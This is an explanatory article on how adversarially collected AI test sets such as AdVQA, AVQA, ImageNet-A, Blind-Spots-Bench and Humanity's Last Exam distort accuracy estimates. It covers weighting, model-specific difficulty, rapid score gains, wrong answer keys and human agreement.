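If real drivers cut in at a certain distance once in 10,000 opportunities, and the simulated vehicle does so once in ten, the weight is one thousandth. A thousand simulated crashes involving this cut-in would count as one crash in ordinary traffic. When a drive includes several altered manoeuvres, its weight is the product of their weights.

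One of the cars crashed 0.046 times per 400-metre drive in the adversarial simulation, or about once every 5.4 miles. After weighting, the estimate was one crash every 1.54 million miles, which matched the rate in a simulation of ordinary traffic within the margin of error Feng and colleagues had set. Someone who mistook the unweighted rate for the rate in ordinary traffic would have overestimated the danger by a factor of about 285,000. The adversarial simulation needed about 23,200 drives to reach the required precision, compared with 141 million for the ordinary one.

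This test avoids each of the problems that prevent weighting in AdVQA, where crowdworkers trying to fool a model provide none of the information that weighting needs. Feng and colleagues measured p from recordings and set q themselves. They left some chance that the selected vehicle would behave normally, so every ordinary manoeuvre remained possible, and they counted the drives that ended safely.

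The recordings covered only daylight motorway driving on dry roads, and the simulation didn't test whether the car could recognise what its cameras captured. The agreement between the two simulations doesn't prove that the car would crash at the same rate on a real road.

### Sampling test questions with known probabilities

The same approach works for questions when builders choose them from an existing pool, because they can set each question's chance of selection. *Active Testing* (2021) explains that using the model under evaluation to help choose test examples biases the result, and it uses weights to remove the bias.

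*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to free-form answers from current language and multimodal models, including the GPT-5.4 series. A smaller model answers every question in the pool ten times. Software sorts the questions into five groups by how much those answers vary in meaning. It then draws a random sample from each group, with proportionally more from groups where the smaller model seems less certain. People provide correct answers for the sampled questions only. The estimate of the larger model's overall error rate is the average of its error rates in the five groups, weighted by group size.

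Suppose a pool contains 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and researchers sample 20 easy and 50 hard. The model fails one of the easy questions and 25 of the hard ones, so its unweighted error rate is 26 out of 70, or 37 percent. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives 0.8 × 5 percent plus 0.2 × 50 percent, or 14 percent. Liu and colleagues proved that the weighted estimate is right on average however the researchers divide the sample, as long as every group contributes at least one question. Adversarial screening breaks this condition because it includes no questions from the group that the target model answered correctly.

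Known selection probabilities don't guarantee a precise estimate. Liu and colleagues also tried giving each question its own weight, as earlier methods did, and found this no better than simple random sampling. The smaller model was sometimes confident about questions that were difficult for the larger one. These questions were unlikely to be selected, so when one was, it had a very large weight and could distort the estimate.

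Their own method needed, on average, 22.9 percent fewer labelled questions than random sampling for the same precision. This reduction is much smaller than the 6,000-fold one in the driving test, probably mainly because failures were far rarer there. The car crashed in about one ordinary drive in six million, whereas a random sample of test questions usually contains plenty of failures.

Builders who screen a pool could use the same principle to produce an adversarial set that also measures ordinary accuracy. In the earlier example, they could keep all 1,000 questions that A failed and a random 900 of the 9,000 that A answered correctly, and count each of the 900 ten times. B would fail 400 of the first group and about 60 of the second, for an estimated 1,000 errors in the full pool. C would fail 400 and about 10, for an estimated 500. The 95 percent margins would be roughly 140 errors for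 B and 60 for C, narrow enough to show that C is more accurate.

A random sample of 1,900 questions would estimate accuracy about as well, but it would contain only about 190 of A's failures instead of all 1,000. If workers had written the questions to fool A, the same procedure would estimate each model's accuracy on everything the workers submitted, but not on ordinary questions.

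## How results depend on the model that was fooled and on later progress

When Sheng and colleagues built AdVQA, they kept no sample of the questions that their target model, MoViE+MCAN, answered correctly. This makes it hard to tell how much of the set's difficulty is specific to MoViE+MCAN and how much any model would face. They also trained a second copy of MoViE+MCAN and tested it on the questions that had fooled the first, which helps to separate these two sources of difficulty.

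### A second copy of AdVQA's target

The second copy had the same design but a different random seed, which controls chance details of training such as the order of the examples. Copies with different seeds usually reach similar accuracy but make some different mistakes. The table gives percentage scores from the preprint. The last row is the average of nine other models that used both the photograph and the question but had no text-recognition system.

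| Model | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| MoViE+MCAN, the target | 73.56 | 10.33 |
| MoViE+MCAN, second copy | 71.36 | 26.64 |
| Nine other models, average | 68.37 | 26.78 |

The second copy was slightly worse than the target on ordinary questions but scored 16 points higher on AdVQA. It did about as well there as the nine unrelated models, which scored between 25.14 and 28.70 percent, so sharing the target's design does not seem to have hurt its score.

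Sheng and colleagues offered two explanations. Workers may have overfitted to the target by finding questions that exploited quirks of that one trained copy. The other models may also have had an advantage, because the researchers chose the checkpoint (saved version) of each one that did best on AdVQA's validation questions. They could not do this for the target, which had to exist before the questions were written.

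The choice of checkpoint can explain only a small part of the gap. In the preprint, training on the validation questions raised VisualBERT's test score by 4.4 points and ViLBERT's by 5.5. Picking a checkpoint makes much less use of those questions, so it should help less.

Overfitting to the target is the better explanation, but the workers didn't need to learn the target's quirks for it to occur. If a model's answers to hard questions depend partly on chance events in training, keeping only the questions it fails selects those on which it was unlucky. A second copy will then get some of them right. This seems to have happened often on yes/no questions, where the opposite of the target's wrong answer is always correct. The second copy scored 52.74 percent on these, about the same as a coin toss, so the score is little evidence of ability. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a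 number, it scored only 14.56 percent.

The target model scored 63 points lower on AdVQA than on VQA v2, and the second copy scored 45 points lower. By this measure, a little over a quarter of the target's drop was specific to one trained copy. The rest also affected the second copy, which the workers had never tried to fool. This supports Sheng and colleagues' view that most of the questions expose general weaknesses in the VQA methods of 2021.

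### Transfer to models that nobody tried to fool

AVQA provides more evidence of transfer, the extent to which examples that fool the target also fool other models. Li and colleagues tested three models that had never been targets. BUTD predates large-scale pretraining on images and text. ClipBERT processed the image as a grid, whereas the targets used a list of detected objects. VILLA-B was a smaller version of the VILLA-Large model tested on AdVQA. The table gives their percentage scores before any training on AVQA.

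| Model | Target in AVQA? | VQA v2 | AVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | No | 67.60 | 19.71 |
| ClipBERT | No | 69.08 | 21.16 |
| VILLA-B | No | 73.37 | 19.68 |
| UNITER-B | Yes | 72.70 | 18.81 |
| LXMERT | Yes | 72.31 | 19.31 |
| UNITER-L | Yes | 73.82 | 20.55 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the workers had found general weaknesses rather than flaws in one design. The scores support this, but being a target may still have made a difference. The models in the table were targets only in the first round, which supplied 10,000 of the 26,400 test questions. Software picked one of the three models at random for each question, so each was the target for only about 13 percent of the test. Even a large disadvantage on those questions would have had little effect on a model's overall score.

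All six models were also close to the lowest score they were likely to get. A version of UNITER-B with the image information blanked out averaged about 18.7 percent over the three rounds, almost the same as the version that could use the images. The questions were hard for every model tested, but similar scores at this level don't show that the models made the same mistakes.

A much smaller set had given similar results three years earlier. *Inverse Visual Question Answering* (2018) describes 282 questions built from the errors of four VQA models. A fifth model, MCB-att, also performed poorly on them, although its errors were not used to build the set.

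### How the choice of target changes rankings

If a set is especially hard for its target, it can also give a misleading ranking of models. Phang and colleagues examined this in their 2021 experiment, in which they filtered four text test sets with each of 18 models in turn. Their filter, a version of an algorithm called AFLite, worked as follows:

1. They gave the filtering model some training on the task, then used it to convert every example into a list of numbers.
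2. They trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the training examples in this form.
3. They removed each test example that more than a set share of the classifiers got right.
4. They repeated the process on the remaining examples until there were few left to remove.

They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples. The filtering model and the tested model were never the same trained copy, but both could come from the same pretrained model, the general-purpose model that researchers adapt to a task. When they did, the tested model almost always fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Only the weakest models, which had no room to fall, kept their places.

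In AdVQA, by contrast, the second copy had no visible disadvantage, probably because the examples were selected differently. AdVQA's workers reacted to single answers from one trained copy, so they collected many of its chance mistakes. Phang and colleagues combined the results of many classifiers, which filters out chance mistakes and leaves errors that come from the pretrained model. MoViE+MCAN also had no joint pretraining on images and text that could have given its copies the same weaknesses.

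Rankings changed most on the two language inference sets, where every model scored close to chance under the strongest filters. On the two commonsense question sets, most models stayed far above chance, and stronger models still tended to rank higher.

Phang and colleagues also tested models on Adversarial NLI, whose questions people wrote to fool a model that answered as they worked. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large, a text model. Most models not trained on the adversarial data scored about 33 percent, the rate for guessing among three labels, though the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, did better. RoBERTa-Large scored well below the guessing rate, so its score mainly reflects how the builders chose the questions.

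For this reason, Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test set's difficulty by the target model's own score. They recommend testing a wide range of models, and suggest that builders could combine several filters so that no single model is at a large disadvantage. AVQA did a simple version of this by choosing randomly among three target models.

### Why small improvements can look large

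Scores on an adversarially collected test set can rise quickly once models become more accurate than the one it was built to fool. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that ResNet-50 failed to label correctly. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 classifiers on many test sets, including ImageNet-A. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to 0.5 percent on ImageNet-A, the rate for guessing among its 200 categories. Among the more accurate classifiers, each extra percentage point on ordinary photographs came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A.

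Simple arithmetic predicts a steep rise like this. Suppose a target misclassifies 10 percent of ordinary photographs, and a new classifier gets a tenth of those right without making any new mistakes. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rises from 90 to 91 percent, while accuracy on a set made only of the target's failures rises from 0 to 10 percent. The more accurate the target, the more an adversarial set magnifies later improvements. This calculation applies only roughly to ImageNet-A, because its photographs came from different sources than the ordinary test photographs.

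Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on ImageNet-A, which suggests that they failed on nearly all the same photographs as ResNet-50. In principle, they could have done well by making different mistakes, like model D in the earlier example of shared errors.

Taori and colleagues contrasted ImageNet-A with ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating the procedure used to build the original ImageNet test set. Classifiers initially lost much less accuracy on ImageNetV2, but later models recovered little of the loss. The best of them, trained on far more data, reduced the drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A problem that causes a large initial drop therefore won't necessarily last longer than one that causes a small drop.

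The researchers also proposed a way to separate robustness from general improvement:

effective robustness = score on the new test − score expected from accuracy on the ordinary test

Researchers calculated the expected score from models that had no special training for robustness. If such models usually score 60 percent on the new test when they score 80 percent on the ordinary one, a model that scores 65 percent on the new test and 80 percent on the ordinary one has an effective robustness of 5 points. For ImageNet-A, the researchers had to fit the expected scores in two pieces that met at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the classifier used to build the set. A new model's expected score on ImageNet-A therefore depends on which classifier the builders chose.

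Taori and colleagues found a similarly quick recovery in text. When Swag, a filtered commonsense test, came out in 2018, the best model scored 59 percent and a human expert 85 percent. Two months later, BERT scored 86 percent. They took this as further evidence that adversarial filtering can create tests that are hard only for a particular class of models.

### Blind-Spots-Bench and the models of 2025 and 2026

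More recent models have also improved quickly on questions that fooled earlier ones. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from students in a graduate AI course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Each student had to propose five questions that looked easy for people but that leading models of about October 2025 got wrong. The researchers reduced the set from about 287 questions to 235 by removing duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models solved easily. Of the remaining questions, 108 use only text, 84 ask the model to produce a picture, and 43 ask about an image.

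In July 2026 the researchers published results for 38 models. Each model that answered in words tried every question four times, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers. Its grades matched human grades on 96.6 percent of a sample of written answers. The table shows scores, in percent, for older and newer models from three families. The standard errors are 6 to 7 points for nearly all image scores and about 3 to 4 points for text scores.

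| Older model → newer model | Image questions | Text questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 → 66.9 | 60.4 → 83.3 |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.5 | 37.8 → 58.7 | 70.6 → 84.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B → Qwen3.5-397B | 32.0 → 48.3 | 58.3 → 71.1 |

There are only 43 image questions, so each is worth 2.3 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95 percent margin of error on the gain from one model to the next is about 18 points. Gemini's 31-point gain is well outside that margin, and GPT's 21-point gain is just outside it. The true margins are probably somewhat narrower, because the older and newer models answered the same questions. The 8-point difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

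The students wrote their questions mainly to challenge two leading models, so Santelmo and colleagues warn that the set may be biased towards those models' weaknesses and may miss others. This bias could also exaggerate progress, because the next version of a targeted model may do better just by making different mistakes.

Alibaba's openly released Qwen models allow a rough check on this, because the students probably did not try to fool them. Qwen gained 16 points on image questions and 13 on text questions. GPT gained 21 and 13 points, so most of its improvement could reflect the same general progress. Gemini gained more than Qwen on both kinds of question, so targeting may also have had an effect. However, the margins of error on the image questions are wide, and the older Qwen model may have made some of the same errors as the targeted models.

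Scores on the text questions in Blind-Spots-Bench also rise with general ability. Santelmo and colleagues found that models generally did better on these questions if they scored higher on the Intelligence Index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's combined score on ten text-only tests. They took this as a sign that the set measures general reasoning and is more than a collection of unrelated tricks. However, the index included Humanity's Last Exam, another test whose builders had screened its questions against models, and the comparison did not cover the image questions.

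The best closed model scored about 10 points higher on the text questions than the best open one, and closed models tended to do better than open models with similar index scores. We would expect the opposite if the questions were still especially hard for the model families that the students had tried to fool. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned open models for popular benchmarks, which would raise their index scores more than their performance on less common tasks. The students' conversations may also have given the companies behind the closed models a chance to learn from these questions, though there is no direct evidence of this.

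Some weaknesses have lasted much longer than any one model. No model in the July 2026 results scored above 57.1 percent on the 21 questions that asked it to count things in an image, the kind of question AdVQA's workers favoured in 2021. Image generators improved but remained unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met 22.6 percent of the 84 requests for a picture, and Gemini 3 Pro Image met 54.8 percent.

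### Separating the causes of a rising score

Scores on a fixed adversarial set can rise because new models don't share the errors of the model it was built to fool, because models have become more capable, or because developers have trained them on the set or on similar questions. Researchers can separate these causes with suitable comparisons.

Suppose a target model scores 0 percent on a set of questions it got wrong, while another model from the same year, equally accurate on ordinary questions, scores 25 percent. A year later, a new model scores 60 percent on the public set but only 50 percent on a private set that the builders made in the same way and at the same time. Of the new model's 60 points, the first 25 come from not sharing the target's errors, the next 25 from better performance on questions of this kind, and the last 10 probably from training on the public questions or close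 copies of them.

For AdVQA, the second copy of MoViE+MCAN gives an estimate of about 16 points for the first amount, an increase that involved no technical progress. Training on similar questions can also raise scores. In 2025 results from Huang and colleagues, ordinary training on VQA v2 raised the AdVQA score of PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model, by about 19 points.

Much of that gain probably came from learning which answers were common and how to word them, rather than from better vision. In another test, Huang and colleagues adjusted only the model's final layer, which turns its internal calculations into an answer. This left the model's processing of the photographs unchanged, but still raised the AdVQA score by about 12 points, nearly two thirds of the full gain, and the VQA v2 score from 54.42 to 78.24 percent.

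Developers of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 seem not to report AdVQA scores, so we can't tell how many of the 2021 questions would still fool the best systems. The large gains on Blind-Spots-Bench suggest that old AdVQA scores would be a poor guide to how these models would perform.

### Humanity's Last Exam since 2025

Humanity's Last Exam, whose expert questions mostly use only text, has a much fuller history of results. When the exam launched in January 2025, o1 had the highest score at 8.3 percent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest* (2026). The organisers thought models could plausibly pass 50 percent by the end of that year. By 12 February 2026 the best score was 48.4 percent, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Artificial Analysis' results page *Humanity's Last Exam* (August 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first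 with 55.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9 percent.

These figures come from different testers. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions, and many leaderboards leave out models that use tools. Such differences are far too small to explain the rise from 8 to about 55 percent, but a gap of two or three points between leaderboards may not reflect ability at all.

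Initial scores on the exam were low because of the screening. When the exam appeared, chatbots were already scoring above 90 percent on popular tests (University of Sydney, 2026). Roughly four fifths of the specialists' attempts failed the screening because models answered the questions correctly, although some attempts were revisions of the same question and one model's correct answer could be enough to reject a question.

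This selection makes later progress look more dramatic, as it did with ImageNet-A. If the launch models could answer 80 percent of the questions the specialists tried, a later model that also solved half of the rest would score 90 percent on all the questions they tried. The same improvement would raise the score on the exam, which contains only questions the launch models failed, from near zero to about 50 percent.

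Newer models probably gained little of their increase of more than 40 points simply by not sharing the old models' errors. Several models had to fail on each question, so the screening removed most questions that were hard for only one of them. Most of the exam also requires exact answers, which a model can seldom guess, whereas the second copy of the model that AdVQA targeted could often be right just by changing "yes" to "no". Most of the increase must therefore come from greater knowledge and reasoning ability, or from training on the exam or similar material.

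Greater ability is harder to separate from training on the exam, because the 2,500 questions have been public since early 2025. Scores on the organisers' private set would help. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) has since moved most of its Intelligence Index to private data. On 27 October 2026 it also replaced Humanity's Last Exam in the index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Scores on the new version can't be compared directly with the old ones, because the mix of questions has changed.

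On other sets, models score near the maximum from the start. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) started from easy questions that some leading model had failed, a much weaker condition than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. When the set was published in November 2026, the five best of 18 models already answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. However much those models improve, their single-try scores can rise by no more than four points.

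## Wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and the human comparison

A model may be unable to earn the last few points on a test because some of the answer keys are wrong. When a key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail. On a held-out test set, these errors lower every model's score by a point or two. Adversarial collection makes the problem much worse because builders keep only the questions that a model appears to fail. They therefore keep nearly all the questions with wrong keys and discard most of the good ones.

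### How keeping failures concentrates mistakes

Suppose builders screen 10,000 questions, 200 of which (2 percent) have wrong keys, with a model whose true error rate is 10 percent. The model appears to fail all 200, whatever it knows. It also fails 980 of the 9,800 questions with correct keys. The builders therefore keep 1,180 questions, and 17 percent of them have wrong keys. If w is the share of wrong keys before screening and e is the model's true error rate, then

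share of wrong keys after screening = w / (w + (1 − w) × e)

The formula assumes that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. On multiple-choice questions the model sometimes will, which makes the true share a little lower.

A better model has fewer real failures, so questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of those the builders keep. The table shows how this share grows as the model improves, assuming 2 percent of the original keys are wrong.

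| Model's true error rate | Wrong keys among kept questions | After checkers catch 80% of wrong keys | Wrong keys that checkers must catch to bring the share down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 4% | 74% |
| 2% | 51% | 17% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 45% | 99% |

A team that reuses its old checking procedure with a stronger target model will therefore get a worse test. The mistakes also limit scores. A model that answered every question correctly would score 83 percent on the unchecked set in the first row and 49 percent on the unchecked set in the second.

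Stricter failure rules have a similar effect, because requiring more models to fail removes many real failures but hardly any questions with wrong keys. In the earlier example of five equally accurate models and 1,000 questions, the models shared half of their failures. If 2 percent of the keys were wrong, questions with wrong keys would make up 17 percent of those that any one model failed, but 29 percent of those that all five failed.

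Adversarial collection also lets in ambiguous questions. If a question has two defensible answers and the key lists only one, a model that gives the other appears to fail.

### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was open to this problem because its organisers screened expert questions with several leading models before anyone reviewed them. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis to compare the answers with published research. It judged about 29 percent of them incorrect or misleading, and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

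The organisers replied in the methods section of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They confirmed that they had not expected reviewers to verify every solution in full, because many of the questions were so specialised. They had relied on other safeguards:

- Before release, they recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions completely. The organisers, the auditors and the questions' authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed.
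- They used the results to find common faults, such as answers that depended on rounding, and removed or revised similar questions. They then audited another 200.
- After release, they paid readers to report errors. As Scale AI announced in April 2025, the organisers removed every error that readers had correctly reported and fixed the set at 2,500 questions. Models' scores hardly changed.

The organisers estimated from the audits that experts disagree with the key on 15.4 percent of the public questions. If that figure comes from the second sample of 200, its margin of error is about five points either way. A separate review they commissioned of biology, chemistry and health questions found about 18 percent disagreement. When they counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer objected, the figure rose to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's. They argued that a single reviewer is not enough,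 because in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted.

They also argued that outside reviewers can't confirm some answers in the literature, because the questions draw on contributors' own experiments. They added that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers had looked for evidence that the answer was correct in general.

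These objections are fair, but the organisers' method is also biased. An author who joins the discussion can supply missing evidence, but can also persuade a less specialised reviewer to drop a valid complaint. Even by the lower figure, nearly one in five of these questions is in dispute.

This can happen even if the original questions were written carefully. If 15.4 percent of the 13,000 questions that got past the models were faulty, that would be about 2,000 questions, or less than 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts. Reviewers presumably removed some faulty questions later, so the original rate was probably higher, but screening alone could raise a rate of 3 percent to 15 percent.

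The organisers also promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending. They have since launched it, according to Wikipedia's article on the exam.

### A corrected version

A team at Alibaba has since checked all 2,500 questions in two stages (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). In the first, outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models tried each question eight times. Internal experts then accepted 668 questions without changes. In the second, two separate teams of experts proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and internal experts chose among these repairs or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The researchers could not settle the other 689, many of them in subjects such as engineering and the humanities.

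More than 668 of the original questions were probably sound, because some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" does not mean wrong. We can estimate how many revisions matter from the models' scores on the text-only questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the seven models with published results. "Revised questions" are those where the researchers changed the question or the answer.

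| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Gemini gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the revised questions. If its whole gain came from those questions, they make up about 26 percent of the set, and the other three models' gains give the same share. Zhai and colleagues therefore seem to have changed the question or answer in about a quarter of cases, well above the organisers' 15.4 percent. Some of these changes only repaired notation, but in every subject the team examined, most of the faults in answers were plain errors. The problem extended beyond chemistry and biology to mathematics, the exam's largest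 subject, where 37 percent of the answers to questions that had not passed the first stage were wrong.

Grok scored 43 percent on the revised questions, compared with 29 percent on the whole corrected set. We would expect this gap if many of the revised questions had never been especially hard and had passed the original screen because their answer keys were wrong.

Another possible explanation is that the correction procedure raised scores by more than a neutral audit would, even though experts made the final decisions. The researchers found suspicious questions by checking where models disagreed with the key, and they let models suggest repairs. They would therefore have been more likely to find a wrong key that models contradicted than one that models happened to match.

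Some of the corrections are also debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another decides which parts to accept. It asked what acceptance rate to expect if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. A model that gave the theoretical answer would have failed the original question, which would have helped the question pass the screening. But an engineer who had run such a system could defend the original answer, and the organisers say they wanted questions based on hands-on experience.

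The corrections raised all seven models' scores but barely changed their ranking. Faulty questions therefore distorted claims about how far models were from a perfect score more than comparisons between models. This distortion grows as models improve. Claude Fable 5 led the original exam with 55.5 percent in August 2026. If 15 percent of the questions are faulty, they could account for roughly 30 percent of the points it lost, and if 26 percent are faulty, roughly 50 percent. These estimates allow for a few answers that matched a wrong key by luck.

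Zhai and colleagues also found that models tended to be confident on questions with a faulty statement or key. Builders with little money for checking could start with questions on which several models confidently give the same answer and that answer differs from the key. This agreement can only help them choose what to check, because models often share the same wrong answer.

### Why people did better on AdVQA than on ordinary questions

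People scored higher on AdVQA than on the non-adversarial VQA v2, the opposite of what we would expect if adversarial collection concentrated bad questions. In the preprint, Sheng and colleagues reported human accuracy of 91.18 percent on the AdVQA test questions and 80.78 percent on VQA v2. The final version gives 89.01 percent for AdVQA, still well above the VQA v2 figure.

The main reason is probably that people, rather than an answer key, decided whether the model had failed. If people are evenly split between two answers to a question and the model gives one of them, the writer has a 50 percent chance of calling it wrong, and so does the majority of the checkers, so only a quarter of such questions are kept. A clear question that the model gets wrong is nearly always kept. The procedure therefore removed many of the questions people disagree about, whereas VQA v2 had no such filter.

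Sheng and colleagues suggested several explanations. The workers had to decide definitely whether the model was wrong, which may have led them to write more specific questions. Their instructions and eligibility requirements also differed from those for VQA v2. They also said the difference could be "just statistical noise", but with more than 23,000 test questions in the preprint, ordinary sampling error would be far too small to explain ten points.

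The mix of question types doesn't seem to explain it either. People agree most on yes/no questions, which were less than half as common in the preprint's AdVQA test set as in VQA v2.

However, the true advantage may be smaller than ten points. On the validation questions, people scored 87.53 percent on AdVQA and 84.73 percent on VQA v2, a difference of less than three points. Human accuracy on VQA v2's validation and test questions should be almost equal because they come from the same source, but the two scores are four points apart. They may have been calculated differently. Agreement among the answers is a more direct comparison. At least three people gave the same answer to 97.7 percent of AdVQA's validation questions, against 93.4 percent for VQA v2.

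Human accuracy on these sets measures agreement between people, including agreement that a question is bad. If most of the ten people mark a question "unanswerable", each of them gets full credit, so a few of AdVQA's broken questions raise the human score. In the preprint, such votes were common enough that a program that always answered "unanswerable" would have scored almost 4 points on the whole test.

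Differences in wording cause the opposite error, in which a correct answer is marked wrong. When Sheng and colleagues asked what a baby was wearing, six people answered "overalls", and others wrote "jumper", "coveralls" and "dungerees". A model that answered "dungarees", correctly spelled, would get no credit. AdVQA's writers and checkers could recognise such an answer as correct and exclude the question, but builders who screened questions with exact-match software would keep the question and count it as a model failure.

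### Human agreement on AVQA

People scored lower on AVQA, which Li and colleagues collected in three rounds. To estimate human accuracy, the researchers chose one of the ten answers to each question at random, scored it against the other nine, and repeated this ten times. The average was 78.15 percent on the test questions, slightly below the 80.78 percent for VQA v2.

AVQA's weaker filter probably explains much of the difference from AdVQA. Nobody voted on whether a question was valid, and a question could pass even if nine people gave eight different answers. The images were also more varied than COCO photographs, which may have made some questions harder to answer.

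In the supplement, Li and colleagues also calculated that a model that always chose the answer earning the most credit would score 93.21 percent, the highest score possible. A typical person scores 15 points lower, either because they choose a less common wording or because they disagree with the majority.

Human accuracy rose from 75.14 percent on test questions from the first round to 78.83 and then 81.15 percent on those from the two later rounds. The later questions were therefore no more ambiguous than the first, even though workers had become better at finding the models' weaknesses. The growing share of counting questions may have contributed to the rise, because people seldom phrase a number in different ways.

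Disagreement explains only part of the models' low scores on AVQA. Even after training on all three rounds, the best target model scored more than 50 points below the human estimate.

### Hard for models, or just hard?

An average human score can hide bad questions, so builders also need a way to judge each question separately. A low success rate can mean that a question is either difficult or broken. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, compare "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean the American state or the country, with "Who founded Tbilisi?" The same share of people might get each one right, but knowing more history helps only with the second, because even an expert has to guess which Georgia the writer of the first meant.

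Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses this difference. It estimates a skill for everyone who takes a test, and a difficulty and a discrimination for every question. Discrimination measures how strongly the chance of success depends on skill. The formula is

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−d × (skill − difficulty)))

where d is the discrimination and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. Software finds the values that best fit the record of who answered which questions correctly, with people and models on the same scale.

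Suppose a person has a skill of 1.5, a model has a skill of 0.5, and a question has a difficulty of 1. If the question's discrimination is 2, the person has a 73 percent chance of answering correctly and the model has a 27 percent chance. If its discrimination is 0.1, as it might be for an ambiguous question, the chances are 51 and 49 percent. The gap between the person and the model almost disappears, although their skills and the question's difficulty haven't changed.

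Sung and colleagues built this margin into a measure called AdvScore:

AdvScore = margin × (1 + information) / (1 + disagreement)

The margin compares the average skilled person with the average skilled model, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. "Information" runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for questions with high discrimination. "Disagreement" measures how much the estimated chances of success vary among the most skilled people. A positive score means people are more likely than models to answer correctly. If a wrong answer key causes both people and models to be marked wrong, the margin is near zero, and so is the score.

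The penalty for disagreement uses estimated chances rather than the answers people gave, so it has almost no effect on a question like the one about Georgia, where every expert has about the same 50 percent chance. Such a question scores low because its margin is small.

Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four sets of text questions, using answers from people and from ten language models released between 2020 and 2024.

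| Set | What it contains | Margin | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVQA | Trivia written by experts to fool models | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Trick Me | Quizbowl questions written to fool a model | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | True or false claims for fact-checking | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge questions that need two steps | −0.12 | −0.21 |

ADVQA, a set of 182 trivia questions without images, is unrelated to AdVQA. Its creators hired trivia writers because crowdworkers had often produced ambiguous questions, such as who led the "final siege" of Constantinople. They also dropped questions that editors or players found unnatural or unclear. ADVQA may have scored highest on its creators' measure partly because they designed both.

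The two negative scores show that a set can stop being adversarial without becoming easy. For example, when asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person answered "No idea", while GPT-4 correctly named James Cameron. The scores for Bamboogle and FM2 have been negative since 2022, and the score for the Quizbowl questions also fell sharply after 2020. All ten models are now obsolete, so people's lead over models on ADVQA has probably shrunk or disappeared too.

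The method needs many human answers, preferably from experts. Applying it to AdVQA or AVQA would also require a record of which person gave each answer, to estimate each person's skill. The method would be of little use for Humanity's Last Exam, because most people would fail a question about a hummingbird's tendons whether its key was right or wrong, and only specialists could tell which it was.

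## Testing a failure again with repeated runs and close variants

Even when a question is clear and its answer key is correct, a model may fail by chance, because current models usually generate their answers partly at random. Researchers can ask the question again to see whether the failure recurs. They can also try close variants, which change the question or image slightly but test the same ability and have known answers.

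### Why models recover on a second run

If a model fails a question 20 percent of the time, it will still answer correctly on about 80 percent of the runs after a failure, because one run has no effect on the next. A builder who keeps the question after a single failure has therefore kept one that the model can usually answer.

How much a model recovers depends on how its failures are spread. The table shows three imaginary models that each score 80 percent on the same 1,000 questions.

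| Model | Chance of failing | Failures on the first run | Of these, correct on the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% on every question | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| B | 100% on 100 questions, 20% on 500, none on 400 | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| C | 100% on 200 questions, none on 800 | 200 | 0 (0%) |

If f is the chance of failing a question, then

chance of failing again after one failure = average of f² / average of f

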